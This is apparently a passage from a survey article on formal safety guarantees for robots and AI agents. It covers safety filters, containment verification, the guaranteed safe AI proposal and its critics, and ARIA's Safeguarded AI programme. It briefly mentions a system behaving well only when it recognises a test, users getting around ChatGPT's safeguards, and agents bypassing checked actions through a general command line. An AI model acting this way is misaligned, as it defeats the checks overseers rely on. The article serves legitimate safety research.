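*Vision-language-action* (VLA) policies receive camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output robot actions. They learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, although some developers refine them with RL. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that such a policy has no representation of the consequences of its actions and no way to abstain, so the paper treats the policy's output as a proposal for another component to check. Verifying VLA policies directly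 seems a long way off. Marzari and colleagues note that these policies rely on transformers, whose attention mechanism breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers use, and that these networks also process histories of varying length.

Most recent work puts a safety filter after the policy. *VLPSA* (2026) gives conditions under which a filter keeps the robot's whole body, and any object in its grip, from colliding with moving obstacles. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies usually output several actions at once, in a chunk, and do so less often than the robot needs commands. If a chunk lasts half a second and a person's hand moves at 1 metre per second, the hand travels 50 centimetres before the policy can respond. The filter therefore checks each action separately. The method requires no change to the policy and no safety data for training. Like any geometric guarantee, it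 depends on knowing where the obstacles are.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits the policy into two modules so that one of them can be verified. The larger module turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers. The smaller module takes this list, along with direct measurements such as lidar distances, and chooses the action. A verifier can then check the smaller module alone, allowing for every value the list might take. With 24 lidar distances and a list of eight numbers, the smaller module would have 32 inputs.

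This works because range measurements are enough to decide whether moving forward would cause a collision. They do not show whether a cup contains hot coffee or a bottle contains medicine, so a rule about either would again depend on the unverified module.

The definition of "unsafe" may also change from one instruction to the next. A filter built on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has one fixed set of unsafe states, and changing that set usually means building or training a new filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as an order to keep away from the glasses. A safety proof for such a filter would have to show that it turns each sentence into the right set of unsafe states.

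These robots can succeed at a task while acting unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) observes that benchmarks typically check only whether the target object ends up where it should, so a robot that breaks a glass on the way to the shelf can pass. *SafeStage* keeps the success test and scores safety separately in the same run. In *To Do or Not to Do*, by contrast, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) offer an "execution guarantee" that concerns completing the task rather than avoiding harm. The guarantee, which resembles a region of attraction, promises the highest possible task success for a camera-driven imitation policy that starts within a certain region of states, despite minor changes at run time. They tested it on a Franka robot arm, and their analysis also produced a recovery policy.

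### Outputs, tool calls and effects

Developers also use RL to train language models that write text, call software tools and carry out long tasks. A guarantee for such a model could cover a single output, a tool call or an effect in the world.

Researchers cannot yet prove anything useful from the model's weights. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. It is easy to prove that the model's next-word probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but this is irrelevant to safety.

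Software can instead check each output after the model writes it. The strongest version applies to code. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof guarantees this even if the model is unreliable, though the specification itself can be wrong. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple adds that such a checker could provide a better training signal for RL. A model can pass a list of test cases without solving the general problem, but a proof has to cover every case.

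Tool calls are the closest equivalent of a robot's actions. When a model issues a call to delete a file, the call has a type ("delete") and an argument (the file's location), so a program can check it against a rule before it runs. For example, if an agent may read confidential files but must not send their contents outside the company, the program can record when the agent reads such a file and block every outgoing message from then on. One can then prove that the allowed states form an invariant set, meaning that an agent that starts in an allowed state always stays in one.

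*Containment Verification* (2026) gives proofs of this type for the software around an agent, so that safety does not depend on the model behaving well. Its theorem applies to a state machine that represents this software, not to the Python program that actually runs. The state machine leaves out timing, hardware, concurrent processes, and side channels (indirect ways for information to leak). The method also covers only rules about typed actions, their arguments, modelled events and the state of the system. A rule can therefore restrict who receives an email, but it cannot prevent the email from misleading its reader.

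The paper also found that a proof can succeed without protecting anything, because a rule about a situation that never arises in the model is trivially true. For example, if a rule restricts the "send email" action but the agent sends its emails through a general command line, the verifier can approve the rule while every email goes unchecked. The paper proposes an extra test to check that each safety rule can apply. It also recommends isolating the agent and having a person review the boundary between the model and the running program, in addition to the proof.

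Guarantees are hardest to give for effects in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers two possible rules for a chatbot. The first is that it must never give harmful advice. Checking this would need a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. The second is that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful, which would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues nevertheless want guarantees to cover such effects.

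### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. For the braking car, the world model would be the equations of motion with a range for the brakes, the safety specification would be the rule that the distance must stay positive, and the verifier would be the calculation of the stopping distance.

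They argue mainly that tests cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Every statistical bound also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, but a system might recognise a test and behave well only there.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

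| Component | Scale | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | 2: a rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

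On these scales, a robot filter that interprets constraints in ordinary language has a level 2 specification. A GP safety proof with a valid confidence multiplier has a level 9 verifier, given its assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

The paper's examples vary greatly in difficulty. When an AI translates a program from one programming language to another, the specification is that both versions do the same thing, and the world model mainly has to describe the possible inputs and attackers. For a household robot, the specification is that "no harm comes to humans" in any home, and nobody knows how to write that down completely. Replacing it with something simpler and measurable is risky because a capable system may satisfy the measure and still cause harm.

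### Can the world model contain the truth?

Critics have concentrated on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical systems. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

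The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be inexact and still support a valid guarantee, as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

This plays the same role as a GP's error bound and has the same weakness, since someone must show that the bound contains the truth. The post gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound. The post suggests monitoring the real system and switching to a backup controller if the data depart from the model, which helps only if the monitor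 detects the departure in time.

Human behaviour is harder to model than a physical material such as rubber. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A wider set is more likely to include what people actually do, but it restricts the system more. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and may step towards it at 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could reach the path in two thirds of a second. To stop within that time, the car can travel at no more than 5.3 metres per second, or about 19 kilometres per hour. For a chatbot, the set would have to include every way in which a reader might be persuaded or might misuse an answer. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and no method for doing so exists yet.

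Dickson makes a similar point about biology, arguing that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues have a narrower near-term goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires no model of the body, but someone has to list the pathogens, and a newly designed one would not be on the list.

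The two sides also disagree about what "guarantee" means. Dickson reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British research programme described below, answers that the specification can include a probability, so the proof only has to show that the risk stays below a stated limit. The paper supports this second reading.

A probabilistic guarantee still weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and ten steps a second, this lower bound falls to 0.005% in a little under three hours. The reply to the critics proposes operating for short periods, each with a new proof, and having a backup controller that can take over, but a new proof from the same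 model does not remove the model's errors.

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and would rather examine the possible threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not make them easier to confirm.

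### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April that nine British teams would develop methods for quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses.

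The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part that was to train specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this training to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The first projects on physical systems continue to their planned end.

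In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann also gives a political reason. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI. Formal proofs also have their best record in software. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components withstood prolonged attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds, too, broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

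Better AI will help with some of the three components more than others. It can search for proofs, and a small checker can confirm them, so people don't have to trust the AI that found them. But Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. The programme therefore also funds work on how people can examine them.

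Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann describes a possible design, similar to the safety filters for deep policies, in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller would be certified as one system. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
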